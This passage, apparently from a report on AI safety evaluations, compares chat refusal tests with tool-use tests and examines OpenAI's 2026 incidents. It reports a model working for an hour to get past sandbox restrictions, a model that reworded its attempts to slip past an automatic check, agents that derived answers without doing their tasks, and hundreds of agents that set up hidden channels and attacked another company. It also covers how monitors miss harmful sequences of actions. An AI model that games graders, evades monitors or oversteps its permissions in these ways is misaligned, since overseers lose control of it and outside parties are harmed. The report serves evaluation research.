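and a lower figure is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Developers can calculate it without tools, graders or human participants, and it tends to improve smoothly as models grow.

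According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed safety standards in late 2026 that would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and require developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a set level of capability. They favour basing those levels on perplexity, combined with other evaluations.

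A level defined this way would be useful only if perplexity predicted what models can do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data on how well measures of this kind predict task performance, and found predictable improvement in only 39 percent of cases. In the others, performance followed a different pattern, such as a sudden rise, a decline or no clear trend. Perplexity could still help to decide when to run expensive tests, but these results give little support for using it to rule a capability out.

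InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges two further problems. Perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies, and they don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at long attacks while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI has published its own models' figures to encourage a common measure, but the figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

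## Chat refusal tests beside tests of tool use

Developers also use easy tests to predict how a model will behave. For example, they can test whether an agent would carry out harmful instructions by sending the underlying model harmful requests in an ordinary chat and counting how many it refuses. The count is useful only if a model that refuses a request in chat also refuses to act on it when it has tools.

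A model uses a tool by writing a structured command, or tool call, which the harness carries out. To look up a patient, for instance, it writes the name of a record-retrieval tool, the patient's number and whether to include protected health information. A model that has learned to refuse a request in chat by writing "I can't help with that" may still write the tool call that would carry it out.

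### The same requests in chat and with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested this with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each request has a plain chat version, a version that gives the model five tools for the subject, and a version that gives it the same tools but adds jailbreak-style pressure to the wording. The harmful prompts form 384 matched triples, which the researchers gave to five open-weight models.

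Claude Opus 5 judged whether each chat response was a refusal. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health information or leaving an approval field blank. The program flagged only 1.4 to 3.4 percent of the runs on harmless requests.

The main measure is *conditioned divergence*, the share of requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call when the model has tools:

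D = (refused in chat and unsafe with tools) / (refused in chat)

Alibaba's Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools and the wording put no extra pressure on it, it made an unsafe call for 150 of those 289, so D = 150/289, or 52 percent. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Qwen3-14B | Unsafe call with tools | No unsafe call with tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
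| Refused in chat | 150 | 139 | 289 |
| Did not refuse in chat | 59 | 36 | 95 |
| Total | 209 | 175 | 384 |

The model refused 75 percent of the requests in chat and made unsafe calls for 54 percent with tools. Those totals alone are compatible with any D from 39 to 72 percent, so an evaluator needs the matched results to tell how often the model refused a request in chat and then acted on it with tools.

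The table also shows how little a chat refusal reveals about this model. It made an unsafe call for 52 percent of the requests it had refused in chat and for 62 percent of those it hadn't. The same calculation for all five models gives:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe with tools, among requests refused in chat (D) | Unsafe with tools, among the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
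| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

All five models were less likely to make an unsafe call for a request they had refused in chat, though for Command R the difference could be due to chance. Refusal rates are less useful for comparing models. Llama and Qwen refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen's D is more than twice Llama's.

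A low D can be misleading too. Command R used a tool for 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It used a tool for 40 percent of harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama, so its low D partly reflects using tools less often in general. An agent that never called a tool would have a D of zero, the best possible result. Evaluators who report D should also report how often the model uses tools on harmless requests.

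D also depends on the system prompt, which the agent's developer writes. Adding safety instructions lowered D in every model, from 25 to 3 percent in Gemma but only from 63 to 39 percent in Qwen. The pressured wording made less difference. It raised D to 66 percent in Qwen and 35 percent in Mistral, but not in the other three models.

### Wording, inconsistency and invented patients

The versions of a request differ in wording as well as in whether the model has tools. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the tool prompts ask the model to use particular ones. A request to "use the patient record tool" may resemble routine office work more than a request for someone's private records does, so a model may refuse it less often even without tools. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the tools, but they also describe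 the failure as intrinsic to the tool setting, which their design can't show. A fourth version, with the tool wording but no tools, would help separate the two effects.

Some of the divergence may also be ordinary inconsistency, because models often answer differently when someone rewords a question. Suppose a model refuses one wording of a request in chat but complies with another 15 percent of the time. A D of 10 or 13 percent would then be unremarkable, but 52 percent would still be striking. The benchmark includes two wordings of each request, so evaluators could calculate this chat-to-chat figure and report it as a baseline for D.

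The five models are also small or fairly old, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. The harness gave them tools but no memory or planning aids, and the researchers recorded the tool calls without carrying them out. In one run, a user asked Gemma to quietly pull a patient's full record. Gemma replied that it could not do this without a proper access request, but it also called the retrieval tool for patient 12345, with protected information included. The user had not named a patient, so Gemma made up the number. In a real hospital, the call might have failed or opened an unrelated patient's record.

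Gupta and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' activations. Using difference-in-means, they found a direction that separates harmful from harmless chat requests, which earlier work had linked to refusal. The signal along this direction was weaker in the tool versions for four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call in all five. Restoring the signal to its chat level removed only 13 to 34 percent of the unsafe calls in four of the models. It removed 90 percent in Gemma, nearly always because Gemma stopped calling tools at all. The weaker signal therefore explains only part of the failure. Strengthening it can also block harmless calls. The setting that removed nearly all unsafe calls in Mistral and Llama also removed nearly 90 percent of calls on harmless requests.

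### Refusals and forbidden calls in a single run

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, had already found a similar problem in six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models always had tools, and Cartagena and Teixeira scored the written answer and the tool calls from the same run. Gupta and colleagues incorrectly describe the study as making each request once in chat and once with tools.

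Their scenarios cover six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and finance, and most contain a forbidden request made with a jailbreak technique. The researchers varied the system prompt, the wording and whether a program monitored or blocked forbidden calls, and ran every combination three times. This gave 17,420 usable runs, of which 3,887 were controls with legitimate requests.

Models sometimes made a forbidden tool call in runs where their final message refused the request and revealed no private data. With a system prompt that stressed safety, this happened in 1.0 percent of such runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31.3 percent for DeepSeek V3.2, the highest of the six models. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, the share reached 79.3 percent for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 runs).

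These percentages are easier to interpret beside the share of all runs with a forbidden call. The table gives both for four of the models, with the prompt that encouraged tool use:

| Model | Forbidden call, all jailbreak and forbidden requests | Forbidden call, runs that ended in a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 7.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% | 34.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 85% | 53.2% |
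| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 79.3% |

Claude, Grok and GLM were considerably less likely to make a forbidden tool call when they refused in writing. GPT-5.2 was almost as likely to make one when it refused as when it didn't, so a company that monitored this agent by reading its replies would have missed most of the forbidden calls it made while refusing.

This study and that of Gupta and colleagues therefore answer different questions. Finding out whether a chat test predicts an agent's behaviour requires running the same request twice, once in chat and once with tools, while finding out whether to trust a working agent's refusal requires the text and the tool calls from one run.

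Some of the single-run results are ambiguous because the tool calls come before the final message. A model may have looked up the data, realised that it was sensitive and declined to pass it on. That is less harmful than handing the data over, although the lookup itself may already break privacy rules. With the safety prompt, the six models together produced 219 runs with both a refusal and a forbidden call, and 167 of those runs had only one such call.

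Some models seem to have relied on the tools to enforce the rules. In one run, Claude recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it and decided not to cooperate. It then tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. A program blocked the calls in that run, but in most of the experiment the tools returned everything a model asked for.

Reluctance to use tools also complicates this comparison. With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80 percent of runs and the other models in 21 to 33 percent. Claude made no tool call at all in 74 percent of its runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools. But making no call is also the right response to a forbidden request,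 so their figures don't show whether Claude was reluctant to use tools or correctly declined. Comparing how often each model uses tools for legitimate requests would help settle this.

A third study, *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), gave seven small open-weight models a tool for fetching web pages and asked them to use a relevant page for a harmful task. Of the resulting calls, 33.6 percent came with a written refusal. This figure is not directly comparable to the 79.3 percent for GPT-5.2, which is the share of refusals that came with calls. The comparable figure for GPT-5.2 is also about a third, because 84 percent of its runs had a forbidden call and 28 percent had both a forbidden call and a refusal.

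### The two assumptions behind questionnaires

Some safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, or which action is right, without asking it to do anything harmful. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) counts ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI among questionnaires of this kind. Ren and colleagues compared both benchmarks with general capability. Another questionnaire asks a model to imagine it is a babysitter and to choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe.

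Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that such a test may show how well a model predicts people's moral judgements. They object when evaluators use it to infer how safely the model will behave in use, which requires two assumptions:

- *Scaffold-generalisation*: the model's answers about a described situation carry over to what it does in the real situation, when a harness gives it tools, memory and instructions.
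- *Situation-generalisation*: the model's behaviour carries over from some real situations to the others that matter.

They focus on the first assumption and give an example of how it could fail. In a questionnaire, a model might read that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then have to say whether it would. An agent working at the same company would receive lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, office gossip and a cheerful email about a software upgrade. It would have to work out that the upgrade meant its replacement, and nobody would suggest that it copy itself. It would also act over many steps, respond to what happened and use any memory and planning aids the harness provided.

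A questionnaire about the model's own conduct also assumes that the model knows what it would do and reports it truthfully. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt both, partly because a model's original training data can't include examples of its own behaviour. A refusal test avoids this problem because it measures what the model does rather than what the model predicts it would do. It still needs scaffold-generalisation to support conclusions about agents.

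Some of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is directly relevant. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a badly behaved model standard chat training, after which it behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Other evidence is less relevant because it concerns what models can do rather than what they are inclined to do. For example, a model with tools correctly answered 27.3 percent of a set of time-related questions, while a similar model without tools correctly answered 3.9 percent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

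Even with their list of differences between chat and agents, chat answers could still predict which agents are safer. As they point out, an extraversion questionnaire is valid if people who score high on it behave in a more outgoing way, even though filling in a form is very different from socialising. The figures from Gupta and colleagues suggest some connection within each model, but a weak one in Qwen. As with the easy tasks in cyber inability arguments, a correlation is not enough to rule out dangerous behaviour.

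The second assumption is a problem for tests of agents too. A few tests can show that a car is safe, because it will behave much the same on other roads. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that nobody can assume this of an AI agent, and that a few serious lapses may make it unsafe. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73 percent of runs with the safety prompt and 16 percent with the prompt that encouraged tool use. A developer who tested it with only one of these prompts would learn little about how it behaves with the other.

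### What chat tests can still contribute

Chat tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and many people use models only in chat. If a model writes instructions for a weapon or encourages someone to harm themselves, the text itself is dangerous, and a chat test can measure how often the model writes such text. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for specific risks in chat. They would also accept one as a test of agents if someone showed that it works, for example by checking, across a range of situations and harnesses, whether it detects models that researchers deliberately trained to behave badly.

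Simple tests of tool use are also cheap, which weakens the argument from cost. Cartagena and Teixeira spent about $120 on their whole experiment and collected the data in two days, using imitation tools that returned invented data and a program that scored the calls. Tests become expensive in the realistic environments that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend, where an agent has working software and real opportunities to cause trouble. A test with imitation tools is therefore also a simple companion to a more realistic one, and it can miss behaviour that appears only in long runs or among many agents, as in OpenAI's incidents of 2026.

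Running the chat test and the tool test on the same requests helps a developer find the cause of a failure. Qwen failed to refuse 59 requests in chat and also made unsafe calls for them, so it may not have recognised them as harmful. It refused another 150 in chat but made the unsafe call anyway, which suggests that its refusal training did not carry over to tools. It failed to refuse a further 36 in chat but made no unsafe calls for them. It may have been more careful with tools, or it may not have used them at all.

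A tool test alone can also make a model look too safe, as Nawal and colleagues found with Mistral-7B. The model fetched the web page for only 7.8 percent of harmful requests, the lowest share of the seven models, but it gave harmful answers to another 59.5 percent from its own knowledge. An evaluator who counted only harmful responses that followed tool calls would have reported a rate of 7.8 percent instead of 67.2.

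Running both tests can also show whether a remedy for chat works for tools. Nawal and colleagues trained each of seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none of which involved tools. Harmful tool calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, and all three still used the tool for at least 94.9 percent of harmless requests. The other four models used the tool less on harmless requests, stopped using it altogether or produced garbled calls, so their results don't show whether refusal carried over. The first three results show that refusal training in chat can carry over to tools, though not reliably. The researchers trained each model only once, and the successes may depend on the particular training settings.

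### Do models recognise simple tests more easily?

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It might refuse more often in order to appear safe, or make a forbidden tool call because it expects no real consequences. If models recognise chat tests more easily than tests with tools, that could explain part of the difference in results. The evidence so far doesn't support the idea that they do, although blunt harmful requests in chat seem easier to recognise as tests than realistic agent tasks.

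*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked questions about where each record came from. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the scale AxBench uses for detection, where guessing gets 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

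Li and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, in which the highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents, so tests of agents were, if anything, easier to recognise. However, agent tests are not necessarily realistic, and a long record contains more clues than a short question. The scores also depend on the examples of real use. Li and colleagues found that the choice of model used to produce these examples accounted for 11 percent of the variation in how test-like they seemed. A direct answer would require comparing a simple and a realistic version of the same test, and neither result comes from such a comparison.

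Making a task realistic may remove some clues that it is a test but leave others. GDPval is a benchmark built from the work of real professions. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind its tasks, the model almost never answered that someone was measuring its performance. But when they asked where the same records came from, it classified more than 89 percent as tests.

These experiments ask the model directly, so Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated, without being asked, in up to a third of runs in which it could scheme against its developers or users. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), the model often understood exactly what such a test was for.

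Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how recognisable a safety test is, along with its results. Evaluators who match a chat test with a tool test would need to measure this for both versions. If a model recognised the chat version more often, it might refuse more often in chat for that reason alone, and D would overstate the effect of giving it tools.

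## OpenAI's 2026 incidents: behaviour seen only in long runs and in groups of agents

On two consecutive days in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed behaviour that a short test of a single agent would probably have missed. In one case, a model working alone for long periods took unauthorised actions. In the other, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and attacked another company.

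### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored use inside OpenAI, it failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox. This model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. In one internal evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's rules ask entrants to post theirs publicly. The model followed the contest's rules and spent an hour getting past the restrictions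 that should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other entrants had already seen the model's method and used it.

The model may have tried to post publicly because its instructions conflicted, but that doesn't justify spending an hour getting past a restriction. An evaluator who ended the run after 30 minutes would have seen only that the model hadn't posted anything.

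A long run may reveal more than a short one simply because it has more steps. If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of trying something unauthorised at each step, it has a 4.9 percent chance of doing so at least once in 50 steps and a 99.3 percent chance in 5,000. But 100 runs of 50 steps would also give a 99.3 percent chance, so evaluators wouldn't need long runs if the number of steps were all that mattered. Long runs are needed because a model's behaviour can also change during a run. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions in long runs, which no number of short runs would reveal. Short runs would also miss a search that succeeds only because the model learns from an hour of failed attempts.

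### Single steps and whole sequences

Many safety controls check one action at a time. They block forbidden actions and require the user's approval for sensitive ones. They fail when the harm comes from a combination of permitted actions. A company may let an employee look up customers' addresses, save a file and send email, but not email the addresses to a stranger. A program that checked each action separately might approve every step.

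In one example from OpenAI, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and tried to obtain them. When an automatic check blocked one attempt, the model changed its approach to get past the check, and described this openly in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. A reader of those comments would have understood what the model was doing, but the automatic check checked for only one forbidden pattern. The tests of refusal with tools have a similar limit, since they check for individual forbidden calls.

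OpenAI concluded that reviewers should also ask what outcome a sequence of actions is leading towards. It built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked at what the model is doing.

### Tests built from observed failures

OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to write new evaluations. It argues that an evaluation is most useful when its tasks resemble real use in kind and length. According to OpenAI, improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. OpenAI gives no figures, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was or how much of it came from other changes, such as training the model to remember instructions.

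OpenAI also tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI acknowledges that a replayed model doesn't always repeat the same action.

A useful baseline here would be a monitor that pauses every session. It would catch every misaligned action but would make the model useless, so the share of misaligned actions caught means little without the share of harmless sessions interrupted. OpenAI says the first version of its safeguards was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, but it doesn't report how many there were.

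Tests built from past failures show whether those failures recur, but they are weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, praised OpenAI for pausing the model but argued that the underlying problem remained, because the model still put finishing its task above its instructions. He also saw no explanation of how OpenAI would catch kinds of behaviour it hadn't anticipated. OpenAI accepts that no fixed set of evaluations can cover everything, which is why it starts with limited, monitored use.

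### Isolated agents that found each other

OpenAI disclosed the second case on 21 July, the day after it published its account of the persistent model. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the company's version. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also conducted an outside investigation, published as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

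The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of text. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. It left out the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages through shared software, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 percent of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

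The trouble usually began with an agent whose task was impossible because the flaw it had to use could not lead to the hidden text. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to derive the right answer to any task without doing it, but they believed that a grader would read the record of each run and reject answers obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. An automatic classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in how the scoring worked.

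OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such grader. An agent could have passed by submitting the derived answer, so a perfect score would not have been evidence that it could exploit the program.

The 1,200 agents were a small minority, at most about 6 percent if OpenAI launched at least 20,000. But of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in. The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on whether one counts all agents or only those in contact with others.

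The investigation behind these figures had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could investigate, agreed the list of questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They couldn't run the research model themselves. They also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it misled them. The number of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from a copy of the message board, but the agents' motives are less certain. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong version of the investigation, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

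### Why a test of one agent misses group behaviour

Agents that share discoveries can be more dangerous than the same agents working separately, even if none of them behaves any differently. Suppose that each agent has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a way out of its sandbox and posts it for the others if it does. The chance that the whole group gets a way out then depends on its size:

| Agents in contact | Chance that the group finds a way out |
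|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,200 | 70% |

An average of 1.2 out of 1,200 isolated agents would escape, but if the agents were in contact, there would be a 70 percent chance that all of them could escape. An evaluator who tested 100 agents one at a time would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no escape.

Agents in a group can also do things that would be pointless for an agent working alone. Some agents on the board ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. Some arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after their own runs had ended. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, though they did not run the experiments needed to confirm this.

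Agents also influence one another's decisions. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A test without peers can't show how an agent responds to such pressure. In rare cases, agents restrained one another. One agent considered emailing a dataset's owner from an account it had no right to use, and asked the board first. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

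OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool. It believes that this training carried over to improvised channels, where cooperation then earned further rewards. This behaviour is emergent in that it appears only when agents are in contact, so calling it emergent doesn't depend on whether abilities emerge suddenly as models grow, which is disputed.

### Short tests, narrow scores and missed warnings

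The two cases are evidence against short tests and narrow scores, not against simple tests, which can also be long. ExploitGym is a complex evaluation, with hundreds of tasks, working software and runs lasting days, but its score records only whether an agent retrieved the hidden text. That score alone would not have revealed the message board or the attack. OpenAI explains the failures of its earlier pre-deployment evaluations mainly by their length, since tests designed for shorter tasks may miss what a persistent model does.

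A summary figure can hide a change even when it measures the right kind of behaviour. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that had contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about the same, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

OpenAI also had warnings that didn't depend on any new test. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After heavy agent activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI fixed several weaknesses and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company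 missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. A baseline would have helped only if the people who saw its result had the authority to stop the evaluation and did so.

### Cheap comparisons that might have given a signal

A simple reference might have revealed the danger earlier, but this is conjecture because OpenAI and the outside investigators describe no such test from before the incident. OpenAI's later analysis gives some support to two candidate references.

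One option is to run the same task with increasing time limits and record how often the agent does something unauthorised. OpenAI later analysed the ExploitGym runs and found that agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to have used the message board. If the rate of unauthorised actions had risen with the time limit in a small trial, evaluators could have seen that longer runs needed closer supervision. A flat rate would have been less informative, because the behaviour might begin just beyond the longest limit.

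The other candidate is a deliberately impossible task. An agent should report that it can't do the task, so anything else it tries shows how it behaves when honest work has failed. Two earlier incidents, in which OpenAI had accidentally made the task impossible, suggest this test would be revealing. The first post on the original message board, in May, came from an agent that lacked a file it needed. A few days before, another agent had tried to get internet access because its task relied on links it couldn't open.

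ExploitGym provides stronger evidence. Its 898 tasks include 198 (22 percent) that no model has ever solved. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Time may explain part of this difference, since an agent that solves its task can stop before it finds the board. Evaluators could test this by comparing agents on possible and impossible tasks after the same amount of work.

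As with τ-bench's forbidden requests, an agent that does nothing would pass, so evaluators would need to include solvable tasks too.

Impossible tasks can also expose a faulty grader, because nobody can legitimately solve them. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. If that applies to its tasks, at least 269 are impossible, yet models have produced correct answers to all but 198. Either the estimate is too high or models have produced correct answers to about 70 tasks in some unintended way. A developer could have noticed this discrepancy without running another agent.

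To test group behaviour most directly, evaluators could give the same tasks to isolated agents and to small groups that can exchange messages, then compare how often they break the rules. Neither report includes such a comparison. In the invented example above, a group of ten would have only a 1 percent chance of finding a way out, so a small group could easily look safe. Evaluators could use less compute by giving a single agent a message board of prewritten messages from imaginary peers. That could show whether the agent joins an attack already under way, but not whether a group of agents would start one.

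After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym, and compared the results under different instructions and harnesses. In preliminary experiments, the rate with the harness and system prompt from its products could be less than a hundredth of the rate with the lighter set-up it uses for research. OpenAI doesn't give the rates themselves. If the result holds up, the research set-up is a poor guide to how often customers would see this behaviour, but the right one for judging the danger of running the evaluation itself.

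## How baselines are chosen and whether to require them

The people who choose a baseline often have an interest in the result. A company advertising a model benefits from a weak baseline, which makes the model's lead look larger. A company arguing that the same model is too weak to be dangerous benefits from a strong baseline, such as the score of specialists with plenty of time. A rule that required a baseline without saying how to choose it would let both companies pick the comparison they preferred.

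### Choosing a baseline

A good baseline tests a specific alternative explanation for a score. If a coding agent's score might come from repeated attempts, the baseline should be the same model with the same number of attempts. If an airline agent might pass by leaving the database unchanged, the baseline should be an agent that does nothing. Evaluators who identify the explanation first can also say what the comparison rules out.

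Evaluators can abuse the choice of baseline by testing an explanation that nobody believes. In Zhu and colleagues' example report for BIRD, the do-nothing agent scores 0 percent, as expected, because every task requires a database query. A program that copied words from the question into a standard query would be a harder baseline to beat.

Evaluators should also choose the baseline before they see any results. Suppose a new system and five simple methods all have a true success rate of 50 percent, and an evaluator tests each on 100 questions. The sampling error in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the five baseline scores will average about 44 percent. If the evaluator reports only that baseline, the new system will appear to lead by about 6 points on average, entirely because of how the baseline was selected.

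*STREAM (ChemBio)* applies the same idea to pass marks. It recommends that developers state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before or after the test. In its invented example, a developer sets a pass mark of 60 percent, the score of science undergraduates, and registers it with an outside party. Without an outside record, readers have to trust the developer's claim that it set the pass mark before the test.

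Evaluators who choose baselines early may miss the best one, because people sometimes think of it only after publication. Gilbert, for example, suggested the constant forecast after seeing Finley's results. Evaluators can still add such a baseline later if they say when they chose it.

Readers also need enough detail to repeat the comparison, including the prompt, the model version, the number of attempts and the form of the test. Even accurate details can mislead them. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI stated that it had used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. On that version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent, so a reader who used o1 as the baseline would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology.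 On the harder version, where a model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The test's makers recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out.

A baseline should be as strong as its kind allows. For a simple method, this means trying several prompts and settings, as the developers of the elaborate system surely did. For a human baseline, it means giving participants enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard. *STREAM* warns that participants without these produce an artificially low baseline, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake of improving a baseline until it is no longer simple, for example by building a program to beat the grader.

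An equal budget is hard to define because evaluators can choose the unit, such as attempts or tokens. Suppose an elaborate agent uses 100,000 tokens in one attempt, while a plain prompt uses 5,000 per attempt and succeeds 10 percent of the time. The plain prompt scores 10 percent if each method gets one attempt, but it gets 20 attempts if each method gets 100,000 tokens. With independent attempts and a reliable way to recognise success, it then scores 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. The gain would be smaller with real attempts, but it could still change which method wins.

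### How often baselines are weak or missing

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews research that uses machine learning to solve the equations for how fluids move. Researchers in this field usually claim that a trained model finds an answer faster than a standard numerical solver. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver, 60 (79 percent) compared their model with a weak baseline.

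McGreivy and Hakim consider a comparison between a trained model and a numerical solver fair if the two have equal accuracy or equal running time, and if the solver is efficient. The first condition matters because a solver can give up accuracy for speed. Suppose a trained model takes one second and has an error of 1 percent, while a solver takes 100 seconds and has an error of 0.001 percent. The model looks 100 times faster, but if the solver can get within 1 percent in half a second, the model is actually slower.

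A numerical solver is a serious competitor, so these findings don't show how AI evaluators treat floors or human comparisons. AI evaluations often omit such comparisons. About a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline. Six of the ten agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed reported a non-AI baseline, such as human expert performance.

Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, got credit for reporting a trivial agent's score, and that agent was a search engine. A search engine can look things up, which is part of what GAIA's tasks require, so it is closer to a simple method than to a trivial agent. Under a strict definition, none of the ten had reported a trivial agent's score.

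Developers sometimes leave out a baseline that is already available. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with human scores. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts. Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests, and the gap on the other three was small enough to be due to chance.

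The comparison is also not entirely fair, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. Readers could easily have misread the matching scores even if Google DeepMind had published them.

Reed and colleagues examined three model reports from spring 2025, chosen because they were among the most detailed. None of the reports specified what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. The researchers had helped write *STREAM*, the standard they used to judge the reports, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing them.

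### What existing rules ask for

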